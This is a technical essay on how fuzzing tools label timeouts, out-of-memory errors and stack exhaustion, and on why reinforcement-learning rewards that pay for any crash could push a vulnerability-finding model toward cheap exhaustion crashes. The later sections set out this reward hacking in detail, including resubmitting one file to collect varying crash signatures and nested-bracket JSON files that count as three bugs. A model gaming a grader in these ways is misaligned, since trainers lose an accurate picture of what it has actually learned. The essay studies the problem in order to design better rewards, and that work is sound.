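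AddressSanitizer also rejects allocations above a maximum size, which is about a terabyte ($2^{40}$ bytes) on 64-bit Linux. A larger request triggers an `allocation-size-too-big` report, and libFuzzer again saves the input with the prefix `crash-`. For a request between 2 GB and a terabyte, AddressSanitizer usually reserves the space, and libFuzzer's hook then ends the run as an OOM.

This makes the label depend on the width of a length field. A four-byte field can specify at most 4.3 GB, so an inflated one produces an `oom-` file. An inflated eight-byte field can specify far more than a terabyte, which produces a `crash-` file. A length of −1 converted to an unsigned 64-bit number also produces a `crash-` file, because it becomes about 18 billion billion. MITRE would classify all of these bugs under CWE-789, and a programmer would fix them with the same kind of check.

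An option named `allocator_may_return_null` changes what happens to a refused request. The C language allows `malloc` to return a null pointer, an address of zero, when it can't supply the memory. By default AddressSanitizer stops the program instead. With the option on, it prints a warning and returns the null pointer:

```
buffer = malloc(size)        # too large: returns null
if buffer is null:           # some programs omit this check
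    return error
buffer[0] = first_byte
```

A program that checks for a failed allocation returns an error instead of crashing. Without that check, it tries to write to address zero and gets a segmentation fault, which AddressSanitizer reports as `SEGV`. The report points to the line that wrote to the buffer, and only the earlier warning mentions an allocation. The missing check is a real defect, since `malloc` can also fail in ordinary use. It can become a memory-safety bug if the program's first write goes to `buffer[offset]` and the file supplies the offset, because the write may then land in memory that belongs to something else.

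### Kills from outside the process

When a machine or container runs out of memory, Linux kills processes with signal 9, which no program can intercept, so neither AddressSanitizer nor libFuzzer can print a message or save the input. Trail of Bits' *FAQ (Fuzzily Asked Questions)* lists this among the reasons a crash may disappear when a tester reruns the input outside the fuzzer, and suggests checking the kernel's log for out-of-memory entries. The FAQ mistakenly associates these kills with signal 6, the abort signal, which a process normally sends to itself, for instance after a failed allocation.

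Outer limits often take effect before libFuzzer's. If a container allows 2 GB and libFuzzer's limit is 2,048 MB, the kernel will usually act first, because it enforces the container's limit as each page of memory is used, while libFuzzer checks memory use once a second. An oracle with a 60-second timeout will also end a slow run long before libFuzzer's default alarm. The server in *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* discards runs ended by these outer limits. If its operators had set libFuzzer's limits lower than the container's, the same inputs would have ended with a libFuzzer message and exit code 70 or 71.

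Testers can also limit a process's address space with the shell command `ulimit -v`, but LLVM's manual suggests this only for builds without AddressSanitizer or MemorySanitizer. Both sanitizers reserve very large address ranges at startup, so an instrumented program could hit the limit before reading any input.

### ClusterFuzz's crash types

ClusterFuzz assigns each crash a type, and Google's *Glossary* for the system lists examples in two groups. The types for security vulnerabilities include heap and stack buffer overflows, uses of freed memory and bad casts. The "other crash types" include Timeout, Out-of-memory and Stack-overflow, along with Null-dereference and failures of assertions, the checks that programmers write into their code.

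ClusterFuzz uses the type to set the report's severity, as Taylor (2019) explained to Chrome's developers in *Episode 9*. A use of freed heap memory is rated high severity, or critical if it happens in the browser's main process, which has no sandbox to contain the damage. The crash location determines which team gets the bug. The classification can also affect who sees the report, because only privileged users can see issues with security implications by default, according to ClusterFuzz's *Triaging new crashes*. This lets an administrator give other people access without leaking sensitive information.

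Google's two lists are open-ended and group crashes by their usual consequences. A null dereference usually just stops the program, which is a nuisance in a video player. The OpenBSD flaw that Carlini and colleagues ranked so highly was a null-pointer write whose entire harm was stopping the machine, yet grouping by crash type alone would place it with the timeouts.

### OSS-Fuzz's limits and priorities

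Google's *FAQ* for OSS-Fuzz says that the service reports a timeout when a single input takes more than about 25 seconds and an OOM when it uses more than 2.5 GB of memory. That time limit is about a fiftieth of libFuzzer's default, so OSS-Fuzz would report the 90-second sort as a timeout bug.

Google treats all of these failures as bugs because of how they affect fuzzing, though it acknowledges in the FAQ that a project's owners may not see them as real bugs. Google (2017) made the same argument when the service was new, noting that not every project regarded such failures as bugs and that owners had fixed about three quarters of those reported.

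Even rare timeouts can take up most of a fuzzer's machine time. Suppose a harness normally tests 1,000 inputs a second, and one input in 10,000 hits a slow path and runs until the 25-second limit. Testing 10,000 inputs takes ten seconds, and the slow one adds 25. The timeout then takes up about 71 per cent of the machine's time, not counting the time to restart the process. Google's *Ideal integration with OSS-Fuzz* accordingly says that every harness should be fast and free of OOMs, and recommends fixing timeouts and memory problems to reach more of the code.

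This reason applies whether or not the input could hurt anyone. A slow path in a debugging function that no released program calls wastes just as much of Google's computing time.

Google's own projects use different time and memory limits. OSS-Fuzz's instructions for reproducing a bug use a timeout of 65 seconds and a memory limit of 2,560 MB. For Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, *Reproducing Crashes from ClusterFuzz* gives a command with limits of 25 seconds and 2,048 MB. A 40-second run would be a timeout under Chromium's limits but not OSS-Fuzz's, and a run that peaks at 2,300 MB would likewise be an OOM only under Chromium's.

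An input can also exceed both limits, in which case the label may depend on the machine's speed. Suppose a parser expands the XML file of about 500 bytes to 3 GB and keeps all the text in memory. With limits of 25 seconds and 2.5 GB, the run ends as an OOM if the parser produces more than 100 MB per second, and as a timeout if it is slower.

OSS-Fuzz's *Bug fixing guidance* recommends that maintainers start with security issues. It then covers functional problems and memory leaks, giving the highest priority among these to bugs that an untrusted user can easily trigger. It describes timeouts and out-of-memory failures as "in general the least prioritised issues to solve".

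The section on timeouts and OOMs doesn't mention stack exhaustion, and it's unclear where it belongs. OSS-Fuzz says security issues include those that AddressSanitizer reports, such as buffer overflows and uses of freed memory. AddressSanitizer also reports stack exhaustion, so a maintainer who classified bugs by reporting tool could put it at the top of the list as a security issue. The glossary classifies by crash type and groups it with timeouts.

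The ranking covers only C and C++. Under the guidance, maintainers of projects in other languages should do their own analysis against their threat model, which describes who might attack the software and how. Languages such as Java and Python prevent most memory-safety bugs, so exhaustion may be among the more serious problems a fuzzer can find there.

### A vendor that scores exhaustion higher

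Code Intelligence, a company that sells fuzzing tools, ranks these crashes quite differently. Code Intelligence's *List of possible Findings* gives each type of finding in C and C++ a severity score:

| Finding | Severity |
|---|---|
| Out of memory | 9.0 |
| Heap buffer overflow | 9.0 |
| Heap use after free | 8.0 |
| Timeout | 7.0 |
| Stack buffer overflow | 7.0 |
| Stack exhaustion | 4.0 |
| Memory leak | 4.0 |
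| Slow input | 2.0 |

An OOM scores as high as a heap buffer overflow and higher than a use-after-free, a bug that Chrome's developers treat as high severity or worse. In the company's list for Java, a timeout gets the same score as remote code execution, 7.0.

The list includes no reasons for its scores. A vendor whose customers run network services might well rank OOMs high because running out of memory can take a service down, but that wouldn't explain why stack exhaustion, which also ends the process, scores five points lower. A trainer who scaled rewards by these scores would give a higher reward for a 12-byte header that triggers a 4 GB allocation request than for a use-after-free.

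### One cause, several labels

The table shows how the tools handle each kind of exhaustion. It applies to 64-bit Linux with libFuzzer's default limits and an AddressSanitizer build. The last column gives the matching entry in Google's glossary, if there is one. The glossary lists all of these entries outside its security group.

| What happens | Which tool reports it | Message and file prefix | ClusterFuzz type |
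|---|---|---|---|
| One request of 2 GB to 1 TB | libFuzzer (hook) | `out-of-memory`, `oom-` | Out-of-memory |
| Many small requests | libFuzzer (memory thread) | `out-of-memory`, `oom-` | Out-of-memory |
| One request above 1 TB | AddressSanitizer | `allocation-size-too-big`, `crash-` | no entry of that name; Out-of-memory fits best |
| The same, with null returned and no check in the program | AddressSanitizer | `SEGV`, `crash-` | Null-dereference, if the address is near zero |
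| The program exits after a failed request | libFuzzer | `fuzz target exited`, `crash-` | no entry |
| Endless loop or very slow run | libFuzzer (alarm) | `timeout`, `timeout-` | Timeout |
| Deep recursion | AddressSanitizer | `stack-overflow`, `crash-` | Stack-overflow |
| Memory use above the container's limit | Linux kernel | none | no entry |

Four of the eight rows end in a `crash-` file, so an oracle that rejected only OOMs and timeouts would still accept many exhaustion crashes. ClusterFuzz's crash types distinguish the cases better than libFuzzer's file prefixes, but even they don't identify the cause when a failed allocation leads to a null dereference.

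People designed these labels to help decide which team gets a bug, who may read the report and what to fix first. A rough label is good enough for this because a developer eventually opens the report. If they find 20,000 brackets in a `crash-` file, they will recognise stack exhaustion within a minute and can lower the bug's priority. In a training run with thousands of attempts per step, nobody opens the file, so any labelling errors go into the reward.

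## How common, repeatable and distinguishable exhaustion crashes are

How much those errors matter depends on how many crashes come from exhaustion. In OSS-Fuzz's early bug reports, the share was about a third.

### Counts from OSS-Fuzz

Ding and Le Goues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, collected 23,907 reports that ClusterFuzz filed on 316 projects between May 2016 and October 2020, and grouped them by crash type. They also searched the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, a public register of known security flaws, for entries that link to these reports. These are the types that matter most here:

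| Crash type | Reports | Share of all reports | Reports with a CVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 4,054 | 17.0% | 2 |
| Out of memory | 2,112 | 8.8% | 4 |
| Stack exhaustion | about 1,530 | 6.4% | 0 |
| Buffer overflow (read) | 1,590 | 6.7% | 16 |
| Buffer overflow (write) | 438 | 1.8% | 40 |

The figure for stack exhaustion is an estimate. ClusterFuzz checked how often 16,211 of the bugs recurred, skipping only timeouts, OOMs and stack exhaustion. Without timeouts and OOMs, the total is 17,741, so the other 1,530 should be stack exhaustion.

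Timeouts were the most common type, followed by integer overflows and then OOMs. Timeouts were about nine times as common as out-of-bounds writes, the kind of bug most likely to give an attacker control of a program. Ding and Le Goues grouped the three exhaustion types with null dereferences, memory leaks and aborts, and found that these six made up 52 per cent of all reports. All six mainly harm availability, meaning that users lose access to the program but an attacker doesn't directly read or change their data.

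These shares come from fuzzing, which mostly alters existing files at random. A model can read the source code first, so its crashes may not come in the same proportions.

Exhaustion crashes rarely get a CVE entry, which is some evidence that they rarely matter. About 9 per cent of the out-of-bounds writes had an entry, against 0.1 per cent of the timeouts and OOMs. But only 98 of the 23,907 reports had one, which Ding and Le Goues consider far too few, since OSS-Fuzz had found thousands of severe bugs. They suggest that many developers don't know what a CVE is for or don't want to request one. Their count also misses any entry that doesn't link to the OSS-Fuzz report. The gap between the types is probably too wide to be explained by unrequested CVEs and missing links alone, though it partly reflects what maintainers already believed about severity.

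Exhaustion bugs also took longer to find. Ding and Le Goues found that the median time from the code change that introduced a bug to the report was 4.8 days for all types, 15 days for OOMs and 32 days for timeouts, excluding bugs that were flaky or recurred constantly. They attribute the delay to how coverage-guided fuzzers select inputs. These fuzzers keep an altered input if it runs code that no earlier input ran. The thousandth pass through a loop runs the same code as the first, so an input that only makes the loop run longer is often not kept. Some fuzzers, such as SlowFuzz and PerfFuzz, look for long running times or large allocations instead.

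Without that kind of search, a model can identify a parser that calls itself once per bracket and write the long file directly. The 32 days are therefore weak evidence of how hard it is for a model to cause a timeout.

### Newer figures

When the service was five months old, Armour and other Google staff reported over 1,000 bugs in 47 projects, and over 300 timeouts and out-of-memory errors. By January 2025 the tracker held 72,660 reports on 1,201 projects, according to Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2025) in *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*. They found that the detection rate is highest in a project's early sessions, because many of the bugs existed before fuzzing began.

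*Does Programming Language Matter?* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent breakdown, comparing 61,444 closed bug reports from 559 projects in six languages. However, its categories mix resource-exhaustion crashes with other bugs. "Resource Management" includes buffer overflows as well as timeouts and out-of-memory errors, and "Control Flow" includes failed assertions as well as stack exhaustion.

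| Language | Bugs | Resource Management | Control Flow | Reproducible bugs (median project) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 5,364 | 48.6% | – | about 85% |
| C++ | 47,128 | 50.7% | – | about 90% |
| Go | 3,180 | – | – | about 50% |
| Java | 2,339 | – | 50.2% | about 85% |
| Python | 769 | – | 79.0% | about 85% |
| Rust | 2,664 | 26.4% | 47.0% | 98.8% |

Suppose "Resource Management" also covers memory leaks and uses of freed or uninitialised memory, as it would under MITRE's hierarchy. The same grouping then covers about 47 per cent of Ding and Le Goues's reports, close to the newer figures for C and C++. The older proportions may therefore still hold, with timeouts and OOMs making up about a quarter of the total, but the figures would also match if timeouts and OOMs had become rarer and buffer overflows more common.

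The figure for Rust is easier to interpret. Its compiler rejects most code that could cause a memory-safety bug, so timeouts and OOMs probably make up much of the 26.4 per cent. The figure will still include some buffer overflows, because Rust lets programmers switch off the checks in marked sections and call C libraries. The mix of crashes a trainer gets therefore depends on the mix of projects. A set of Rust programs has fewer memory errors to find, so exhaustion would presumably be a larger share of the crashes a model could cause.

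### Reruns

A flaky crash doesn't recur, or recurs differently, when the same input runs again. Ding and Le Goues classed 13 per cent of all the bugs they studied as flaky, but 30 per cent of the timeouts and 20 per cent of the out-of-memory crashes. Among the remaining bugs, 8.4 per cent were flaky.

The true rates of flaky crashes are higher, because most of these crashes never entered the data. Google's *Fixing a bug* explains that ClusterFuzz doesn't treat a flaky crash as important, and files a report only if the same crash appears very frequently even though no input reproduces it reliably.

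Timeouts are flaky mainly because the limit applies to elapsed time. An input that needs 22 seconds on an idle machine is within OSS-Fuzz's limit of about 25 seconds. If other work on the machine makes the same run take 20 per cent longer, it needs 26.4 seconds and counts as a bug.

Hardware can also affect whether a timeout is repeatable. OSS-Fuzz's fuzzing machines have a single core, according to Google's *Frequently Asked Questions*, so a decoder that splits its work across eight threads may time out there but finish quickly on a developer's laptop. The time limits can differ too. An input that takes 40 seconds exceeds the limit during fuzzing but not the 65-second limit in OSS-Fuzz's reproduction command.

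Out-of-memory crashes can also be hard to repeat because libFuzzer runs thousands of inputs in one process. OSS-Fuzz warns maintainers that a bug may depend on internal state built up over hundreds or thousands of runs. Suppose a library keeps a cache and adds 1 MB to it for each file. After roughly 2,500 files, the process reaches OSS-Fuzz's limit of 2.5 GB, and libFuzzer saves whichever file it was reading. Run alone, that file uses about 1 MB. The cache may well be a defect, but no single file can reproduce the crash.

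An input that exceeds its limit by a wide margin fails reliably. A 12-byte header that requests 4 GB will fail under a 2 GB limit on any machine, and an endless loop will time out on any hardware. Most of the exhaustion bugs in the data (2,829 timeouts and 1,688 OOMs) were not flaky. Rewarding only repeatable crashes would therefore remove the borderline cases but keep most of the exhaustion crashes.

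Even the borderline cases can get through if a model may try again. Let $p$ be the chance that one run of an input exceeds the limit. If the oracle requires three runs to agree and the runs are independent, it accepts the input with probability $p^3$. For $p = 0.5$ that is one in eight. After $k$ submissions of the same file, the chance of at least one acceptance is

$$1 - (1 - p^3)^k,$$

which for five submissions is about 49 per cent. Real runs aren't independent, because a busy machine tends to stay busy for a while. Three runs in quick succession will therefore agree more often than the formula predicts, and a slow spell could turn a 22-second input into a perfectly consistent timeout.

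Reproducibility also varies a great deal between languages, as the table from Shirai and colleagues shows. They don't break it down by crash type, so the low figure for Go can't be attributed to exhaustion. They mention race conditions, in which the result depends on the order in which threads run, and uninitialised memory as common causes of unreproducible crashes. If nearly all of Rust's "Resource Management" bugs were timeouts and OOMs, and 20 to 30 per cent of those were flaky, at most about 92 to 95 per cent of Rust bugs would reproduce, but in the median Rust project 98.8 per cent do. The comparison is rough, because a median over projects isn't the same as a share of all bugs, but it suggests that exhaustion crashes don't have to be as flaky as they were in the older data.

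### Unfixed bugs

Ding and Le Goues found that 86 per cent of flaky bugs had no verified fix, compared with 12 per cent of non-flaky bugs. Flakiness only partly explains why exhaustion bugs go unfixed, because 21 per cent of non-flaky timeouts and the same share of non-flaky out-of-memory bugs also remained unfixed. Maintainers took a median of 10 days to fix a non-flaky timeout, compared with 2.8 days for an out-of-bounds write.

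The researchers attribute this to the bugs' low severity and to how tedious they are to work on, since testing each possible fix means waiting for the slow run again. Some maintainers have also told OSS-Fuzz that fixing a timeout made their code more complicated, and OSS-Fuzz acknowledges in its guidance that the fix may not be worth it.

According to Google, ClusterFuzz closes its report on a flaky crash as verified if it detects no such crash for two weeks. The bug may not have been fixed, though, because faster machines might also stop the crashes.

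As a result, old exhaustion bugs stay in the code. The bugs still unfixed when Ding and Le Goues collected their data had been open for a median of 437 days. A trainer who builds tasks from current open-source projects will inherit some of these bugs, and they will be available to the model on every attempt.

### One report per harness

An oracle must check whether two crashes are the same before it can count bugs or reward a model for finding a new one. Fuzzing tools usually compare crash signatures, which combine the type of fault with the top few functions in the stack trace. ClusterFuzz builds a similar signature, called the "crash state" in Google's glossary.

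*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) says that identifying a bug by a signature of the function names at the top of the stack works only if the functions that identify the bug are distinctive and still on the stack when the program crashes. In its example, a program can reach the same faulty code from a function `f` or a function `g`. The top three functions on the stack are the same either way, so a signature of three names correctly groups the two crashes as one bug. A signature of two names would wrongly add crashes from a separate bug, in a different function that corrupts the same string and then calls the last two of those three functions.

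A buffer overflow usually produces a repeatable and distinguishable stack trace when AddressSanitizer stops the program at the faulty access, but a timeout often doesn't. If a parser is stuck in a loop that reads a chunk, computes a checksum and copies the data, the time limit can expire during any of those steps, so one file can produce three different traces. Two unrelated loops can also produce the same trace if both spend most of their time in the same sorting function. In an out-of-memory crash, the functions that allocated most of the memory may have returned long before the total reached the limit, so they are no longer on the stack.

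Google says it has no good way to deduplicate timeouts or out-of-memory crashes, so OSS-Fuzz reports only one of each per harness at a time. Once the maintainers fix that one, OSS-Fuzz files another.

This rule lowers the exhaustion counts above. If a harness has five slow paths, only one timeout report is open at a time, and the other four paths are never reported unless someone fixes the first. Memory errors have no such cap, and signatures tend to overcount them. *GPTrace* (2025) compares several deduplication methods, including Crashwalk, which groups crashes by a hash of their stack traces. Crashwalk rarely put two different bugs in one group, but it often split one bug into many groups, even in test programs with only one bug. Both effects make exhaustion look rarer than it is relative to memory errors, so its share of the inputs that crashed a program was probably more than a third.

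### Fuzz blockers

A fuzz blocker is a bug that the fuzzer hits so often that it hinders further testing, because a run that crashes never reaches any later code.

Suppose an image decoder reads the dimensions, allocates memory, decompresses the data and then converts the colours. If 95 of every 100 altered files declare an enormous picture and crash the decoder at the allocation, only five reach the decompressor. Testing the decompressor as thoroughly as if the allocation never failed would take 20 times as many files, and a buffer overflow in the colour conversion could go unnoticed for months.

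ClusterFuzz labels bugs that block fuzzing so that maintainers know which fixes would help the fuzzer most. Ding and Le Goues found the label on 1,773 of the 16,211 bugs that ClusterFuzz checked, or 11 per cent. None of these was a timeout, an OOM or a case of stack exhaustion, because ClusterFuzz's source code excludes those types from the label. The researchers guess that the developers excluded them because they block fuzzing so often that the label would be uninformative. This guess fits Google's advice that fixing timeouts and OOMs often improves coverage.

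Maintainers can easily work around the most common labelled blockers by turning off leak detection or compiling the program without the assertion that keeps failing. Exhaustion requires a change to the program or the harness. OSS-Fuzz suggests a patch that applies only during fuzzing, or a harness that limits input size. Limiting input size avoids some deep recursion and slow loops, but it doesn't prevent exhaustion caused by a 12-byte header, and it may hide a memory-safety bug that needs a large file.

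A model has the same problem, because a file that fails at the allocation gives it no information about the decompressor. Unlike a fuzzer, a model can read the code, work out that the picture must be small, and write a file that gets past the allocation, but it needs a reason to do so.

### One input, two verdicts

Sheng and colleagues describe a case in which signatures work badly for stack exhaustion. Their benchmark's grader runs each submitted file three times. It builds a signature for each run from the fault type and up to three function names, after removing functions from the sanitizer, the fuzzing engine, the system libraries and the harness. A file counts as a new crash only if all three runs crash with the same signature and the model hasn't already produced that signature in the current attempt.

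On turn 66 of an attempt at ImageMagick, a model submitted the 150,032-byte file that sends four functions into endless recursion. All three runs crashed with the same signature, and the grader accepted the file as a new crash. On turn 87 the model submitted the identical file. All three runs crashed again, but they produced two different signatures, so the grader rejected the file as unstable.

Nothing about the bug had changed. The signature depends on which of the four functions in the circle is at the top when the stack runs out. Ignoring any helper functions, there are four possibilities:

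```
AcquireExceptionInfo    | AcquireSemaphoreInfo    | NewLinkedList
AcquireSemaphoreInfo    | NewLinkedList           | InitializeExceptionInfo
NewLinkedList           | InitializeExceptionInfo | AcquireExceptionInfo
InitializeExceptionInfo | AcquireExceptionInfo    | AcquireSemaphoreInfo
```

If one full cycle of recursive calls uses 1 KiB of stack, starting a few hundred bytes further along is enough to make the stack run out in a different function. Linux varies the stack's starting position slightly each time a program launches, which may explain the variation here. Removing the sanitizer's and the fuzzing engine's functions from the trace doesn't eliminate the variation, because it is in ImageMagick's own functions.

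In general, a circle of $m$ functions can give up to $m$ signatures for one defect, and more if the stack sometimes runs out inside a helper function. The three-run rule is a partial defence. If all four signatures were equally likely on every run, three runs would agree with probability

$$4 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^3 = \tfrac{1}{16}.$$

But the model loses only a turn when the grader rejects a file, and the grader doesn't record rejected signatures, so the model can still collect them with a later submission. With the same odds, a model that submitted this one file 100 times would collect about three of the four signatures on average.

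There is also a way to get several signatures without relying on luck. Imagine a JSON parser in which `parse_value` calls `parse_array` or `parse_object`, each of which calls `parse_value` again, and nothing limits the depth. These three files, continued for long enough, all exhaust the stack:

```
[[[[[[[[
{"a":{"a":{"a":
[{"a":[{"a":[{"a":
```

One trace contains `parse_array`, another contains `parse_object`, and the third contains both. A grader that compared function names would count them as three bugs. Reducing each trace to its repeating cycle of functions could avoid the ImageMagick problem, but the grader would still count three bugs here because the cycles differ. A programmer would fix all three crashes with one depth counter in `parse_value`.

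Sheng and colleagues count at most three signatures per task because one defect can produce many. They also clear the list of known signatures after every attempt, which suits a benchmark because each attempt should start fresh. In training, clearing the list would let a model earn reward for the same defect repeatedly. If a trainer used the same rules and gave a reward of 1 for each new signature, one missing depth counter could earn 3 in every attempt at that task, or 48 across a group of 16 attempts.

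Submitting the three JSON files could also earn a larger reward than a better find. Suppose that in a group of 16 attempts, one submits the three files and earns 3, another finds a heap buffer overflow with a single signature and earns 1, and the rest earn nothing. The average reward is 0.25, so the advantage is 2.75 for the JSON files and 0.75 for the buffer overflow.

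## Why a policy paid for any crash would drift toward exhaustion

A policy could drift toward exhaustion even without a bonus for new signatures, though such a bonus can make exhaustion earn more reward than a buffer overflow. Suppose every crash earns 1, whatever its type, and every other attempt earns 0. If many targets have an exhaustion crash within reach, exhaustion is easier to trigger than memory corruption, and the same few templates work on many targets, then attempts at exhaustion earn reward more often than attempts at memory-safety bugs. Training then makes attempts at exhaustion more common.

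### The four premises

There is fairly good evidence that a model could find exhaustion crashes. Timeouts, out-of-memory errors and stack exhaustion made up about a third of OSS-Fuzz's early reports, and maintainers left many of them unfixed. Some targets, such as JavaScript engines, can hardly avoid exhaustion, because they take programs as input and a one-line infinite loop is a valid program. Trainers also can't easily pick targets that contain only the intended bug. Brumley says that half of the hand-written challenges in the Cyber Grand Challenge, an automated hacking contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, contained vulnerabilities that the organisers didn't know about, even though DARPA had spent $60 million on the contest.

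Exhaustion crashes can account for a third of reports without affecting a third of targets. Most of the 23 JSON libraries in lovasoa's comparison survived deep nesting or stopped cleanly at a limit. An oracle that ignores timeouts and processes killed from outside also removes many of the exhaustion crashes available to a model.

Writing a bracket file is far easier than finding the values that trigger a buffer overflow in well-tested code, but the size of the gap depends on the model. Brumley reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos each triggered 39 of 41 vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and that several weaker models triggered about half. The test started from known flaws, so it is weak evidence of how well models discover new ones. Still, a policy that can already trigger memory errors 95 per cent of the time would gain almost nothing by switching to exhaustion.

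The model uses the same parameters for every task, so what it learns on one program affects what it tries on others. If a template crashes 200 of 1,000 training programs, each success makes the model more likely to try it on the rest. The exact bytes that overflow one buffer rarely work elsewhere, but the skill of finding them does transfer. A model that learns to look for copies whose length is never checked can do so in any C program, which is what the trainer hopes for.

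Some evidence also suggests that familiar tricks transfer badly. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) describes agents that learned to gain administrator rights on Linux machines. When the reward included a bonus for finishing in fewer rounds, the agents often tried familiar exploits before inspecting the machine. After 1,000 training steps, their success rate on unseen scenarios was 8 percentage points lower than without the bonus in both comparisons (75 against 83 per cent, and 79 against 87). Each figure comes from only 100 runs, so either drop could be due to chance, though two drops of the same size are more persuasive. Success on the training scenarios stayed high throughout. A policy can therefore come to rely on a routine that succeeds in training scenarios even if it works less well on new ones.

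The trainer decides whether both kinds of crash earn the same reward. Sheng and colleagues' prompt defines a crash as anything that triggers "a sanitizer error, failure, or timeout", but they use it to benchmark finished models. The training run in *MiMo-V2.6* rejects crashes that don't match the intended bug. The argument therefore applies to trainers who choose the simplest rule, which is to reward any crash, and it isn't known how many do.

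### An illustrative model

Suppose the policy decides at the start of each attempt whether to try to cause resource exhaustion or to find a memory-safety bug. At first it chooses exhaustion 20 per cent of the time. Exhaustion attempts succeed 60 per cent of the time and memory-safety attempts 5 per cent. These numbers are invented to illustrate which way training pushes the policy and how strongly.

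Let $p$ be the probability of choosing exhaustion, and let a single adjustable parameter $z$ determine it through $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The expected reward per attempt is

$$J = 0.6\,p + 0.05\,(1-p),$$

and its slope with respect to $z$ is

$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = p(1-p)(0.6 - 0.05) = 0.2 \times 0.8 \times 0.55 = 0.088.$$

The slope is positive, so training raises $z$ and the policy chooses exhaustion more often. The direction depends only on which choice succeeds more often. The factor $p(1-p)$ affects the speed, and it is zero for a policy that always makes the same choice, because there is no other choice to compare it with. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski et al., 2026) uses an update of this kind to analyse policies with many possible actions.

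If exhaustion earns nothing, the slope becomes

$$0.2 \times 0.8 \times (0 - 0.05) = -0.008.$$

The policy now moves away from exhaustion, but the push is eleven times weaker.

Adding the slope to $z$ over and over gives a rough idea of the course of training under the any-crash reward:

| Updates | Attempts that choose exhaustion | Average reward | Memory-safety crashes per 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
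| 0 | 20% | 0.16 | 4.0 |
| 12 | 50% | 0.32 | 2.5 |
| 36 | 90% | 0.55 | 0.5 |

The number of updates depends on the step size, which is arbitrary here. The important result is that the average reward more than triples while the rate of memory-safety crashes falls to an eighth of its initial value. This would look like a very successful training run on a chart of average reward. With exhaustion excluded, the same step size would take about 135 updates just to bring exhaustion's share down from 20 to 10 per cent.

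The drift is much slower if the policy rarely chooses exhaustion at the start. A policy that begins by choosing it 1 per cent of the time needs about 200 updates to reach 50 per cent, instead of 12, so a short training run might end before anyone noticed a change.

The least realistic assumption is that the success rates stay fixed. A policy gets better at what it practises, and if its memory-safety attempts came to succeed more than 60 per cent of the time, the drift would reverse. Suppose a second parameter controls the memory-safety success rate $s$ in the same way that $z$ controls $p$. The push on that skill is

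$$(1-p)\,s(1-s) = 0.8 \times 0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.038$$

at the start. Once 90 per cent of attempts go to exhaustion, it is about 0.005. The drift thus reduces the practice that could have reversed it. By the same formula, the initial push on skill at exhaustion is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.048, so that skill would improve too. The outcome is a race, and a model that starts out good at finding memory errors could win it.

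### The price of excluding exhaustion

Excluding exhaustion makes rewards rarer. At the start, 16 per cent of attempts crash the program in one way or another, and 4 per cent crash it through a memory error. The chance that a group of 16 attempts contains no success is

$$0.84^{16} \approx 0.06 \quad\text{if any crash counts, and}\quad 0.96^{16} \approx 0.52 \quad\text{if only memory errors do.}$$

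In a group without a success, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, though it takes as much compute to run as any other. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which covers training a model to write database queries with groups of 16 attempts, uses dynamic sampling, in which the trainer generates more groups than it needs and keeps only those with mixed rewards. With the invented numbers, that would take about 17 attempts per useful group if any crash counts and about 33 if only memory errors do. Larger groups would also help, but each would need about 68 attempts to bring the share without a success back down to 6 per cent.

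So exclusion roughly doubles the cost of a useful group. But the groups it silences had nothing to teach about memory errors. Under either rule, 48 per cent of groups contain at least one memory-safety crash. The any-crash rule adds the groups whose only successes are exhaustion. Plyusov and colleagues give a general formula for the chance that a group of $N$ attempts has mixed rewards but contains none of a rarer kind of success:

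$$(1-\tau)^N - (\mu-\tau)^N - (1-\mu)^N$$

Here $\mu$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds in any way and $\tau$ the chance that it succeeds in the rarer way. With $\mu = 0.16$, $\tau = 0.04$ and $N = 16$, the result is about 46 per cent. In nearly half of all groups, the any-crash reward would reinforce only exhaustion, because no attempt in the group would produce a memory-safety crash.

This kind of narrowing seems to happen in real training. Plyusov and colleagues found that on one set of competition maths problems, groups of eight gave better results than groups of two on a single try but worse results with 256 tries. When they gave less weight to groups with many successes, a 7-billion-parameter model's chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 tries rose from 64.1 to 70.3 per cent, on average across their maths tests. But their weighting wouldn't separate a bracket file from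 a buffer overflow in the same group, because both would still have the same advantage.

Exhaustion-only groups may still have some value, because a model that has never used a harness can learn from them how to write a well-formed file, run it and submit it. This matters most for weak models. If memory-safety attempts succeeded only 0.5 per cent of the time, excluding exhaustion crashes would leave 94 per cent of groups with no success, and the model would learn very little.

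### Groups in which every attempt crashes

The opposite problem appears late in the drift, when all the attempts in a group often succeed. Once the policy has settled on exhaustion and practised it, its success rate should rise well above 60 per cent. At a 90 per cent success rate, all 16 attempts succeed in about 19 per cent of groups, and at 98 per cent, in 72 per cent of groups. Every reward in such a group is 1, so the average is also 1 and every advantage is zero.

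When all 16 attempts receive a reward of 1, their advantages are all zero, so the reward no longer changes the policy. If one of them happened to find a heap buffer overflow, it would also receive 1, and its advantage would still be zero.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) report a reward that stopped providing a learning signal in this way. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control rule had allowed or blocked a request. Unusually, a program can work out exactly which features of the request determined the decision, so the quality of every explanation is known. One version of the reward checked only whether the model named the right decision. The model could already do that, so the reward reached its maximum almost at once, and 137 of the 150 training steps carried no learning signal. Explanation quality went from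 0.731 to 0.714, a change within the margin of error, while training on the exact reward raised it to 0.871.

Dynamic sampling would discard groups in which every attempt crashes and shift training to programs with mixed results. That saves compute, but the successes on those programs may also be exhaustion crashes.

### Brumley's easiest bug

Brumley describes a very similar drift. When a program has several vulnerabilities and the grader checks only for a crash, he says, the model "will just continue to find the easiest vulnerability", which limits what it can learn. He says he sees this in every leading language model and in most of the benchmarks he knows.

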